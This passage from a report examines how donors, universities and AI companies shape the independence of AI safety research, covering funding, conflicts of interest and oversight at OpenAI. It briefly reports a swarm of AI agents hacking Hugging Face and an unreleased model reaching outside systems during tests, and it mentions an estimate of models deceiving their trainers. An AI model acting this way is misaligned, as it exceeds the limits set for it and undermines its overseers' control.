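The recommenders are independent of the donors, but many are colleagues or competitors of the applicants. Two of the nine who agreed to be named in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has since joined Google DeepMind, was in the Fairness Track. The process therefore brings in a wider range of opinion than one donor has.

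Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The fund had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million but recommended $63.13 million for 115 grants. Almost half of that, $31.22 million, came through the Freedom Track, for which the fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million.

Ethan Ashkie, the head of the company that runs the process, acknowledged in September that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays. The company did not forward some of the grants that evaluators had recommended. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on contested grants, and later corrected earlier messages that had wrongly suggested this panel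 could veto grants. One of the four panel members whose names are public is FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that has received money from the fund.

Three days after announcing the results, the fund withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The stated reason did not concern his research findings, but other grantees will have noticed that they can lose a grant over what they say in public.

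### Do donors reward belief in catastrophe?

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the best-known academic version of this charge. They studied how the AI safety community recruits people and forms its views through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Many of the community's founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, because people who already find the danger plausible enter the field, produce work that treats it as urgent, and so attract more money and more people like themselves.

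In an October 2023 article for Politico, Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative future disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination. The article established who funded the fellows, but it could not show what advice the same offices would have received from staff with other backers.

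A similar complaint concerns journalism. Coefficient's public records show two grants totaling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says donors have no control over its reporting.

The money does tilt the field in some ways, by design. Coefficient's AI programme exists to reduce catastrophic risk, and Project Tailwind rejects proposals for anything else without reading them. None of the 13 profiles in Manifund's bulletin mentions a programme for testing whether the danger is exaggerated. Grantees whose research showed that a particular risk was negligible would also weaken the case for their own next grant. The same is true of a cancer charity's grantees, but they can count patients, while AI-risk researchers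 often have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

Outside funding doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. People who think the danger is tiny rarely want to spend their careers on it, whether or not a donor would pay them. A survey showing that grantees are more worried than other AI researchers would therefore be weak evidence of donor influence, since one would expect the same result if funding had no effect on their views. As with company money in social media research, one would need to know what accepted and rejected applicants believed beforehand. Manifund makes proposals public, so a small comparison of this kind is possible there, but Coefficient does not publish the proposals it turns down.

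In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger replied that events have borne out the warnings colleagues gave many years ago. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient had helped get started. Berger also describes himself as a former sceptic who expected each year that AI progress would slow and was wrong each time.

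This is a good reply to anyone who thinks funding alone produced the field's concerns. Coefficient began paying for AI safety in 2015, when there was little to see, and much of what its staff expected has since appeared. The reply is less useful for judging whether a given grantee's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is too high. Berger may have changed his mind partly because of the evidence and partly because he spent a decade among colleagues who already held that view.

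Coefficient has sometimes paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it held an essay contest to find arguments that might change its views on AI. One of the two $50,000 top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Another prize went to an essay that estimated a less than 1% chance that a model would, by default, deceive its trainers about its goals. The prizes totaled $225,000, which is small compared with its grants but more than a funder would spend if it wanted only agreement.

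Coefficient also has less at stake than many of its grantees in whether AI is dangerous. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and if its staff decided the danger was small, they could move the money to malaria or farm animal welfare. An institute that works only on AI risk would have to close or find a new subject. If there is a bias towards alarm, it may well be stronger among the grantees than at the funder.

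### Does money from AI companies make the field soft on them?

Critics on the other side point to the donors' investments. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In its announcement, Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the nonprofit now called Macroscopic. These investors or their foundations are behind four rows of the table, which account for about 85% of the 2025 money. Very few people in 2021 had both money and an interest in AI safety, and they funded both Anthropic and the nonprofits. Their 2021 investments don't show what each of them owns today.

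Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that any large return would go back into philanthropy and that the couple wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no stake in OpenAI, though their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. Forbes estimated the Anthropic shares at $500 million in November 2025 and later put the holding at no more than 0.8% of the company. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, which would make a 0.8% stake worth $12 billion, more than Coefficient has given away in its history.

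Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too, where he led the latest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass combined both charges in a long post that drew nearly 5 million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic wealth funds alarming journalism through Tarbell, which raises Anthropic's value, and also funds METR, which then gives the company favorable assessments. METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that they bring no personal benefit. Berger said the shares did not go to Coefficient.

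Protos, which reported the dispute, did not check Bass's claims. The loop Bass described would require alarm about AI to raise Anthropic's share price, and METR to judge Anthropic more gently than the facts warrant. Bass traced a path for the money but, going by Protos' account, did not demonstrate either step. Moskovitz's answer addresses personal enrichment, but a foundation that holds Anthropic shares still has a subtler interest in the company's success, because it can give more away when Anthropic does well.

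Berger also rejects the idea that Coefficient is an extension of the company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith. That description would be wrong at present, because Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from Facebook, but it could become more accurate as Anthropic's founders and staff begin to give.

### The money that has not arrived yet

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. Many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires.

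The founders' pledge alone is about 200 times the 2025 total in Manifund's table. As an illustration, if the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion a year, about what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But the pledges are not legally binding, the share price may fall, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

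Anthropic's revised scaling policy requires that external reviewers have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky himself has pointed out that Anthropic's employees have many friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. His remark appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published by Tarbell, with a disclosure that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder.

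Critics expect donors from the industry to favour work that their companies find acceptable. Evaluations and technical research can make a company's products safer and easier to sell, unlike a campaign to stop it from training its next model. Holly Elmore, who runs one such campaign, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". An Anthropic employee has also publicly predicted that donations from the company's staff will have a considerable pro-Anthropic bias.

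Coefficient turns down many proposals, including ones it considers good, and its staff may simply doubt that protests work. Those doubts could come partly from years of friendship with people at Anthropic. Outsiders can't separate these explanations for a rejection without seeing how Coefficient rated similar campaigns that did not threaten AI companies.

Some of the donors' behaviour is evidence against the charge. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, lists speed limits, off-switches and stricter liability for AI among his funding priorities, all of which could cost Anthropic a great deal. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections between frontier AI companies. Redwood, which took Coefficient's money, helped investigate a serious failure at OpenAI. But OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so a better test would be a harsh report on Anthropic by a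 nonprofit that depends on Anthropic wealth.

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group whose allied political committees back candidates in favour of stronger AI safety rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to that side, and several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter. These donations show that people with Anthropic shares do fund efforts to regulate AI, although the money doesn't go to research. The regulation they support, such as mandatory testing by outside auditors, would still let Anthropic build more powerful models.

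The two charges can therefore both be true. A donor can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that a careful company should be the one to build it. Such donors would give little to researchers who think the danger is small or to activists who want all the companies to stop. If this is happening, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than groups whose work the companies can use, and the gap should widen once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. No one appears to have made this comparison yet.

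Nonprofits might start adapting to new donors before the money arrives. Coefficient is helping its grantees grow, partly to prepare them for a large increase in donations that it expects. An organisation that plans its 2027 budget around gifts from Anthropic staff has a reason to be tactful about the company in 2026. This is a plausible suspicion, but nobody has documented a case so far.

A budget that depends on AI shares also creates a risk unrelated to anyone's motives. The Next Web pointed out that if AI companies lose much of their value, the money for checking them shrinks too. A company under financial pressure may take less care over safety, so the checks could become more important just as donors have less money to fund them.

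### The OpenAI Foundation

The funder with the closest ties to a company is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs both. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the Foundation's AI resilience programme, which includes the safety of AI models. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that Jacob Trefethen, who runs the Foundation's work on diseases, came from Coefficient.

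Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. At the end of 2025, it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which summarises a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. One per cent of that total would nearly equal what all 13 funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

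Until recently, OpenAI's nonprofit gave away very little. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024 the nonprofit gave $7.6 million, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million, apparently nearly all of it to community organisations, which fits the zero in Manifund's table.

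In March 2026 the Foundation pledged at least $1 billion within a year for health, jobs, AI resilience and other causes. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants, and it has no application process for AI safety work. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 is therefore little more than an educated guess.

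A researcher on a Foundation grant who found a serious danger in OpenAI's models could lower the value of nearly everything the Foundation owns. But the Foundation's board also has authority over OpenAI, so unlike Coefficient, it could act on such a finding. It is impossible to judge which matters more in practice while the grants are secret. A public list of grants would at least show whether the Foundation pays for independent tests of OpenAI's products, and published results would show whether any of the findings were unwelcome.

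### What funders and grantees do about it

Coefficient announced on 22 October 2026 that it and Good Ventures will, by default, give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. Coefficient says the purpose is to avoid having a financial interest in companies that the AI policy they fund would affect. The foundation reports that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

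This is a strong measure for the investments it covers, because once the malaria charity owns the shares, a rise in their price doesn't increase Coefficient's AI budget. But Manifund describes the policy as applying to companies in which Coefficient and Good Ventures invest, whereas the Anthropic shares came from Moskovitz's own investment in 2021. The couple has not said publicly which nonprofit holds them. Giving shares away also doesn't address marriages, friendships or the prospect of a job at Anthropic.

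The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. More than a dozen donors in several countries fund it, and none dominates. Its restrictions exclude what may become the largest pool of AI safety money in the world, but it still expects to direct about $100 million in 2026. The published rule does not mention people who only own shares in AI companies, a group that could include almost any wealthy donor now that Anthropic is publicly traded.

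Grantees can also reduce their dependence on any one funder by having several. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 and says its range of funders protects its research independence, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But the funding behind its five principal supporters overlaps. One is Coefficient, and another is a Georgetown University centre that started in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. A third is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up. That fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI could probably survive the loss of any one supporter, but it still depends on Tuna and Moskovitz's giving and on the AI industry.

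Small donors could help researchers stay independent, but they are becoming harder to reach. Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, whose roughly 2,000 individual donors had helped some nonprofits show that they did not depend on large funders or industry.

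## What does a university post allow an AI-risk researcher to do?

A professor with a permanent university salary can study AI risk for decades without having to please Coefficient Giving or Anthropic. Universities employ about a fifth of the technical field, according to the September 2025 count. But these researchers usually work in small groups around one professor, so most of them presumably have no permanent post. Even the professor has to find outside money for much of the group's work.

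### Professors, research fellows and doctoral students

Tenure is an appointment that a university can end only on narrow grounds, such as serious misconduct or a financial emergency, and it exists to protect academic freedom. A tenured professor can publish evidence that a company's model is dangerous, or that a popular fear about AI is groundless, and keep the job. Tenure therefore gives a professor a good deal of personal independence, and strong publication independence unless the professor has given up some of it in a contract with a company.

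A university post does less for agenda independence, because it pays the professor's salary but not the costs of a laboratory. A philosopher needs little more than time and a library, but a computer scientist needs doctoral students, engineers and computing power. Grants pay for most of these, and funders decide what the money is for.

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to learn why the field does so little research with human participants, such as experiments on how people use chatbots. One academic had fully developed a proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and could not find the estimated $300,000 it required. Tenure would not have covered that cost. A doctoral student estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.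 When grants are scarce, researchers have a reason to choose tests that need only a computer, whether or not those tests answer the most important question.

The survey respondents, about 71% of whom worked at universities, rated how much various obstacles had affected their research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while the effect on their careers averaged 0.93. Because the question was about research with people, the last figure is not evidence that academics feel free to criticise companies or donors.

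A research fellow typically has a two- or three-year contract funded by a grant. During the contract, the fellow can normally publish as freely as a professor. But if the university loses interest in the fellow's subject, it can let the contract run out without having to dismiss anyone.

Doctoral students depend on a single supervisor for advice, references and often money. One student told Bo and colleagues that their supervisor only wanted better benchmark scores and progress towards human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look conventional. Another student's mentors opposed any work with human subjects. In both cases the pressure came from inside the university, not from a company or donor.

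A student with a personal fellowship relies less on their supervisor's grants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that offers such fellowships, is not taking applications for its doctoral programme in autumn 2026, according to Manifund.

### Two centres with the same main donor

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford came to rely on funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Oxford closed FHI in 2024, while CHAI still exists.

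Open Philanthropy helped launch CHAI with a grant in August 2016. It hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to try working on AI safety, and would establish the subject as part of mainstream machine learning. It later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, for research and student training.

By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $120,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the three funders' total. These figures exclude any money from the university and other sources, so CHAI depended on Open Philanthropy somewhat less than that percentage suggests.

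Some of the support went through a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for its work with CHAI, after professors and students suggested that more engineering help would speed up the research. A further $500,000 over two years paid for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. A nonprofit can hire an engineer without asking a university to create a post, which mattered a great deal at Oxford.

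The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that early on it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The European Union funded the institute's first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, from 2006 to 2008. The staff delivered what they had promised and used the project as cover for working on the questions they really cared about.

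Until 2016, FHI got 60% of its money from the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that James Martin had endowed. Private donors and the reinsurance company Amlin each provided another 20%. Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models could fail together. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for the institute, which eventually handed it to another Oxford group.

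Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. The money had few restrictions, so FHI's researchers could finally choose their own topics. By about 2019 the institute had roughly 40 staff.

Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The faculty, which controlled FHI's appointments, had little capacity to process new hires, and in 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising. FHI also found it nearly impossible to recruit senior people from outside philosophy. One of its administrators counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. In 2021 the institute's largest team left Oxford to escape these restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would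 not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

FHI had itself wanted short contracts. Sandberg explains that firing people at Oxford is practically impossible, so FHI hired for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those it took on. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant that the faculty could close the institute by waiting for the contracts to expire.

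Sandberg blames slow administration and FHI itself, which "did not invest enough in university politics". Nothing in his account suggests that the faculty objected to FHI's conclusions about AI. He warns that his history is not unbiased, and the faculty would probably tell it differently. The university would not or could not accommodate the independence that a donor had paid for, but even by the account of people who were angry about the closure, it did not censor FHI.

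The two centres had the same main donor, so the source of the money can't explain why only one survived. CHAI was still active in 2026, when it served on the outside panel that advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on contested grants. Two cases are too few to say whether the difference lay in the department, the country or the people. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum.

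### Computing power, models and data

A university can give a researcher an office and a salary, but it can't give access to an unreleased model or to records of how millions of people use a chatbot, because companies own those. Companies also supply much of the computing power. Manifund reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

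Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry and gains when AI spreads, though it doesn't compete with Anthropic or OpenAI. Academics who accept its donated computing time may never hear from the company about their findings, but they will know that a project designed around that computing can't continue without it. The same applies to a research group that gets free access to a company's models. No public figures show how much academic AI-risk research relies on such gifts, so it is hard to say how strong the pressure is.

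Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to train AI models, announced a smaller offer, a $5 million fund, in September 2026. The fund can pay for researchers' hours, fees for using commercial models, and time with experts from Mercor's platform. Universities and nonprofits in the US and Britain can apply. So can small start-ups that "do not sell AI training data", a condition that excludes Mercor's competitors.

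### How academics see company research

The people Bo and colleagues interviewed had mixed feelings about this dependence. A manager at a nonprofit said that companies have commercial reasons to make their models look extremely robust, and that outsiders trust the results because they assume the companies employ the best scientists. Several academics also doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. But interviewees acknowledged that companies have real-world usage data and talented staff that universities can't match.

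Universities have ethics boards that review studies with human participants, but many companies and nonprofits do not. The nonprofit manager therefore pays for fellowships for university students, who can do the research under academic oversight. A governance researcher argued that companies that want rigorous research should behave more like academics. But a doctoral student in technical safety saw prejudice against academia as well, because many people in AI safety think that little of the good research has come from traditional academia.

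Of the 17 interviewees, 14 were at universities and only one worked in industry, and Bo and colleagues are all academics. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what academics suspect about company research, but not of whether those suspicions are right.

### Where the doctorates go

Universities train most of the people AI companies want to hire. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that the share of new AI PhD graduates going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020.

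These figures cover all of AI, and "industry" means any company, so they don't show how many AI-risk researchers joined a frontier company or whether anyone's opinions changed on the way. But they are relevant to how much protection a university post offers. If most doctoral students expect to work for a company, some may avoid a topic or tone that could put off an employer, long before they apply for a job. Tenure protects the supervisor from this worry, but not the student who runs the experiments.

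Researchers could test this by surveying students early in their doctorates about where they hope to work, then tracking what they choose to study. Comparing the papers of students who went to companies with those of students who stayed would not be enough, since the two groups probably had different interests to begin with.

### Who chooses the academics that companies fund?

AI companies also pay for university research directly. How much influence they gain depends on who picks the topics and the recipients.

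The AI Safety Fund dates from late 2023 and has over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back it, along with several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an association the same four companies founded, took over.

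Four of the fund's 11 latest recipients are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The Illinois project tests how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and the Morgan State project compares how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The Forum says the winners were chosen from over 100 proposals in a rigorous review, but its announcement doesn't name the reviewers.

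The fund had already set the topics by inviting proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as fake images. A result on any of these could embarrass a company, but a professor who wanted to examine whether the companies keep their own safety promises would have struggled to fit the project under any of the four. The fund now appears to be winding down, and Manifund found no new recipients in 2026.

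Companies that back the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project fund researchers through a government body rather than directly. The project has more than £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropic funders. An academic with an idea that OpenAI would dislike has a better chance of getting money from this project than from a fund that OpenAI's own association runs. It is hard to judge how much better, because nobody has published what each backer gave. If one company supplied half the money, the institute would have to consider what would happen if that company left.

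Bo and colleagues list the Alignment Project among the grant programmes that mainly target technical work, and argue that the wording of such calls discourages people from even proposing research with human participants. A public body can narrow a field's agenda in this way, just as a company can.

In a third arrangement, the company is one of several joint funders. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation invited proposals on multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. They offered up to $10 million in total, in grants of up to $1 million over one or two years. Two of the five funders belong to Google, which builds the kind of agents this research would examine. The call closed in August, and by 1 November the funders had not announced the recipients.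 The list of recipients should show whether the funders were willing to pay for tests of Google's own products.

Public funding avoids the commercial interest that comes with company money. AI Forge, a US programme, offers universities about $1.5 million each for one year of research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance (evidence that a system will behave as intended). The defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it with the government's AI testing centre. A single award is larger than the biggest grant in the multi-agent call.

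But the agencies set the topics, and DARPA's job is to serve the American military. FHI's experience with the European Union suggests that researchers in this position write the proposal the agency wants and try to fit their own questions around it. Short awards are also a problem, because a doctorate takes several years and a professor who hires a student on a one-year award has to hope for another grant.

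### Professors with a second employer

Some professors work for both a university and a company. Dawn Song, whose group at Berkeley appears in the 2025 head count, also has a post at Meta. Tenure protects only the university job. The company can still end its own employment of the professor, and it may want to approve papers that use its data.

The philosopher Daniel Greco does contract work for an AI company. Commenting on *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* (O’Connor and Callender, 2026), an article about conflicts of interest (COI), he said he already files a disclosure form with his university and will add the AI work when he next updates it. So the university may learn of a new tie some time after it begins, and such a form is of little use to readers of his papers unless the university publishes it.

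Disclosure rules can also be unclear. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that professors in California must disclose travel that private funders pay for. Patrick Lin, another California professor, replied that they must do so only if they make decisions for the university or the trip is part of a research grant. The two may have had different universities' rules in mind. If two professors who study research ethics and technology disagree about what they must report, others are probably getting it wrong.

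Universities can review industry funding as well as require researchers to disclose it. The University of California allows its staff to take money from tobacco companies, but every such gift triggers a special review. O'Connor's co-author Craig Callender, of the university's San Diego campus, mentioned this as a step between simple disclosure and a ban. A university could treat money from AI companies the same way.

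### The philosophers' letter

In July 2026 O'Connor and Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose their ties to industry. Most scientific journals already have such rules, but few philosophy journals do, because companies used to have little interest in philosophers. "In the last 5 years, there's been much, much more connection," O'Connor told *Science*, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ philosophers, and The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* describes a suspicion that companies are "ethics-washing", or using philosophers' good name to look responsible.

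The philosophy blog Leiter Reports reproduced the letter's main demands. Authors would have to report jobs, consulting, grants and investments that relate to their research. They would also have to report ties that involve no payment, such as unpaid advice, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Including free access makes sense for AI, where access to a model can be worth more to a researcher than a small grant.

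许 (2026), in *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*, a report in China Science Daily, adds that the letter proposes a standard checklist, which journals would publish with each paper. Journals would also seek disclosures for papers already published and, if authors fail to disclose, correct or retract papers where necessary. By 12 July more than 200 people had signed, including the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes. A representative of *The Journal of Philosophy* promised that its editors would consider the letter before reopening submissions in August.

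Lin signed too, but worried that few academics could work out who sponsored every conference trip of the past 20 years, and that other people could use information collected for a journal's readers against an author. Another commenter suggested a public register that authors would keep up to date and cite in their papers instead of listing everything each time. Lin also asked whether reviewers and editors should have to disclose their ties, since they decide what gets published. Some publishers already expect this of editors. A Cambridge University Press policy requires them to declare competing interests and step aside where appropriate.

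The sharpest criticism came from the philosopher Victor Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI but has taken no money from the industry. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), he accepts that journals should require disclosure, but thinks that requiring disclosure of personal relationships goes too far, that requiring it retroactively holds people to a rule they did not know about, and that a correction is usually enough when someone fails to disclose.

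Kumar's main objection to the letter is that the bias in AI ethics is against AI. Most work in the field is critical, he argues, because journals prefer to publish criticism and grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem. He adds that academics have personal reasons to dislike a technology that helps students cheat and threatens their status. A few company-funded philosophers, he says, make the literature slightly more balanced. He also fears that the comparison with tobacco will lead to measures harsher than disclosure, since nobody thinks disclosure is enough for tobacco companies' scientists.

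When Greco asked what further steps might follow, Callender said that he and O'Connor want only transparency, though he personally favours cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco. Kumar later asked whether AI companies are any less harmful than tobacco or oil companies and, if not, why philosophers should not cut ties with them too. Callender did not answer that question in the discussion, but he did tell Kumar that biased work can do harm even when it is uncommon. Most research on smoking and lung cancer had public or non-profit funding, and a handful of scientists were still able to cast doubt on climate change before legislators and journalists.

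Callender seems right on this point, because a lawmaker who wants a reason not to regulate needs only one respectable paper. But Kumar has identified a real gap in the proposal. A philosopher whose career rests on warning about AI also has an interest in the conclusion, and no checklist will record it. This gap matters more than usual in AI-risk research, because the donors who believe in the danger may be as important as the companies that want to play it down. The letter covers grants from any source, so it would at least make those donors visible.

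Disclosure helps most when a reader has to take something on trust. Readers can check a philosophical argument for themselves, as Kumar notes, but they can't see which objections the author left out or which questions went unasked. Knowing who funded the work gives them a reason to look for what is missing, but it doesn't produce the missing work. If companies fund ten philosophers who argue that a life without jobs can be meaningful, and nobody funds the opposite view, the literature will still be one-sided even if all ten disclose their grants.

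Disclosure rules also work only if researchers follow them. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, many authors left out company ties that the journals required them to disclose. Philosophy journals would need someone to check disclosures, and most have no staff for that. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a company may not be free to fill in the form. One commenter raised this problem with O'Connor and Callender, but no one in the discussion took it up.

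## What are the terms of safety work inside an AI company?

A researcher who leaves a university for a frontier AI company gives up any hope of tenure but gains access that a university can't provide. Company safety staff can examine a model before its release, run experiments on the company's computers and ask the people who build the model to fix any problems they find. But managers can reassign them, the company has rules on what they may publish, and their pay usually depends partly on its share price.

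### What safety teams do

OpenAI's safety systems group does a typical mix of safety work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, under Johannes Heidecke, who led it from 2024 until July 2026, the group worked on alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and reward systems that score a model's answers against written rules during training. Other safety staff decide how a model should behave. At Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith works on a constitution that describes the character the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have.

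In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that a frontier company is unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in its most advanced models and publish the results, set an example for how to assess danger, and warn governments with the credibility of a firm that builds the technology. But Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things even when they would cripple its business.

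Safety concerns can stop expensive work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. The pause came after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests, so it doesn't show how much a warning from safety staff would have achieved alone.

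### Who can overrule them?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, a group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews reports on a model and its safeguards. This Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability therefore has to convince the advisory group, which then has to convince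 the executives.

The committee is somewhat separate from those executives. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in September 2024, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The advisory group is harder to assess because the framework doesn't name its members. OpenAI told Obsolete in 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group and that the chair would rotate every year. Agarwal left the company in July 2026. A former employee complained to Obsolete that even insiders found it hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety and whether those promises had been carried out.

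OpenAI can also change the rules. In May 2026, it called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), and by August it was preparing a new version.

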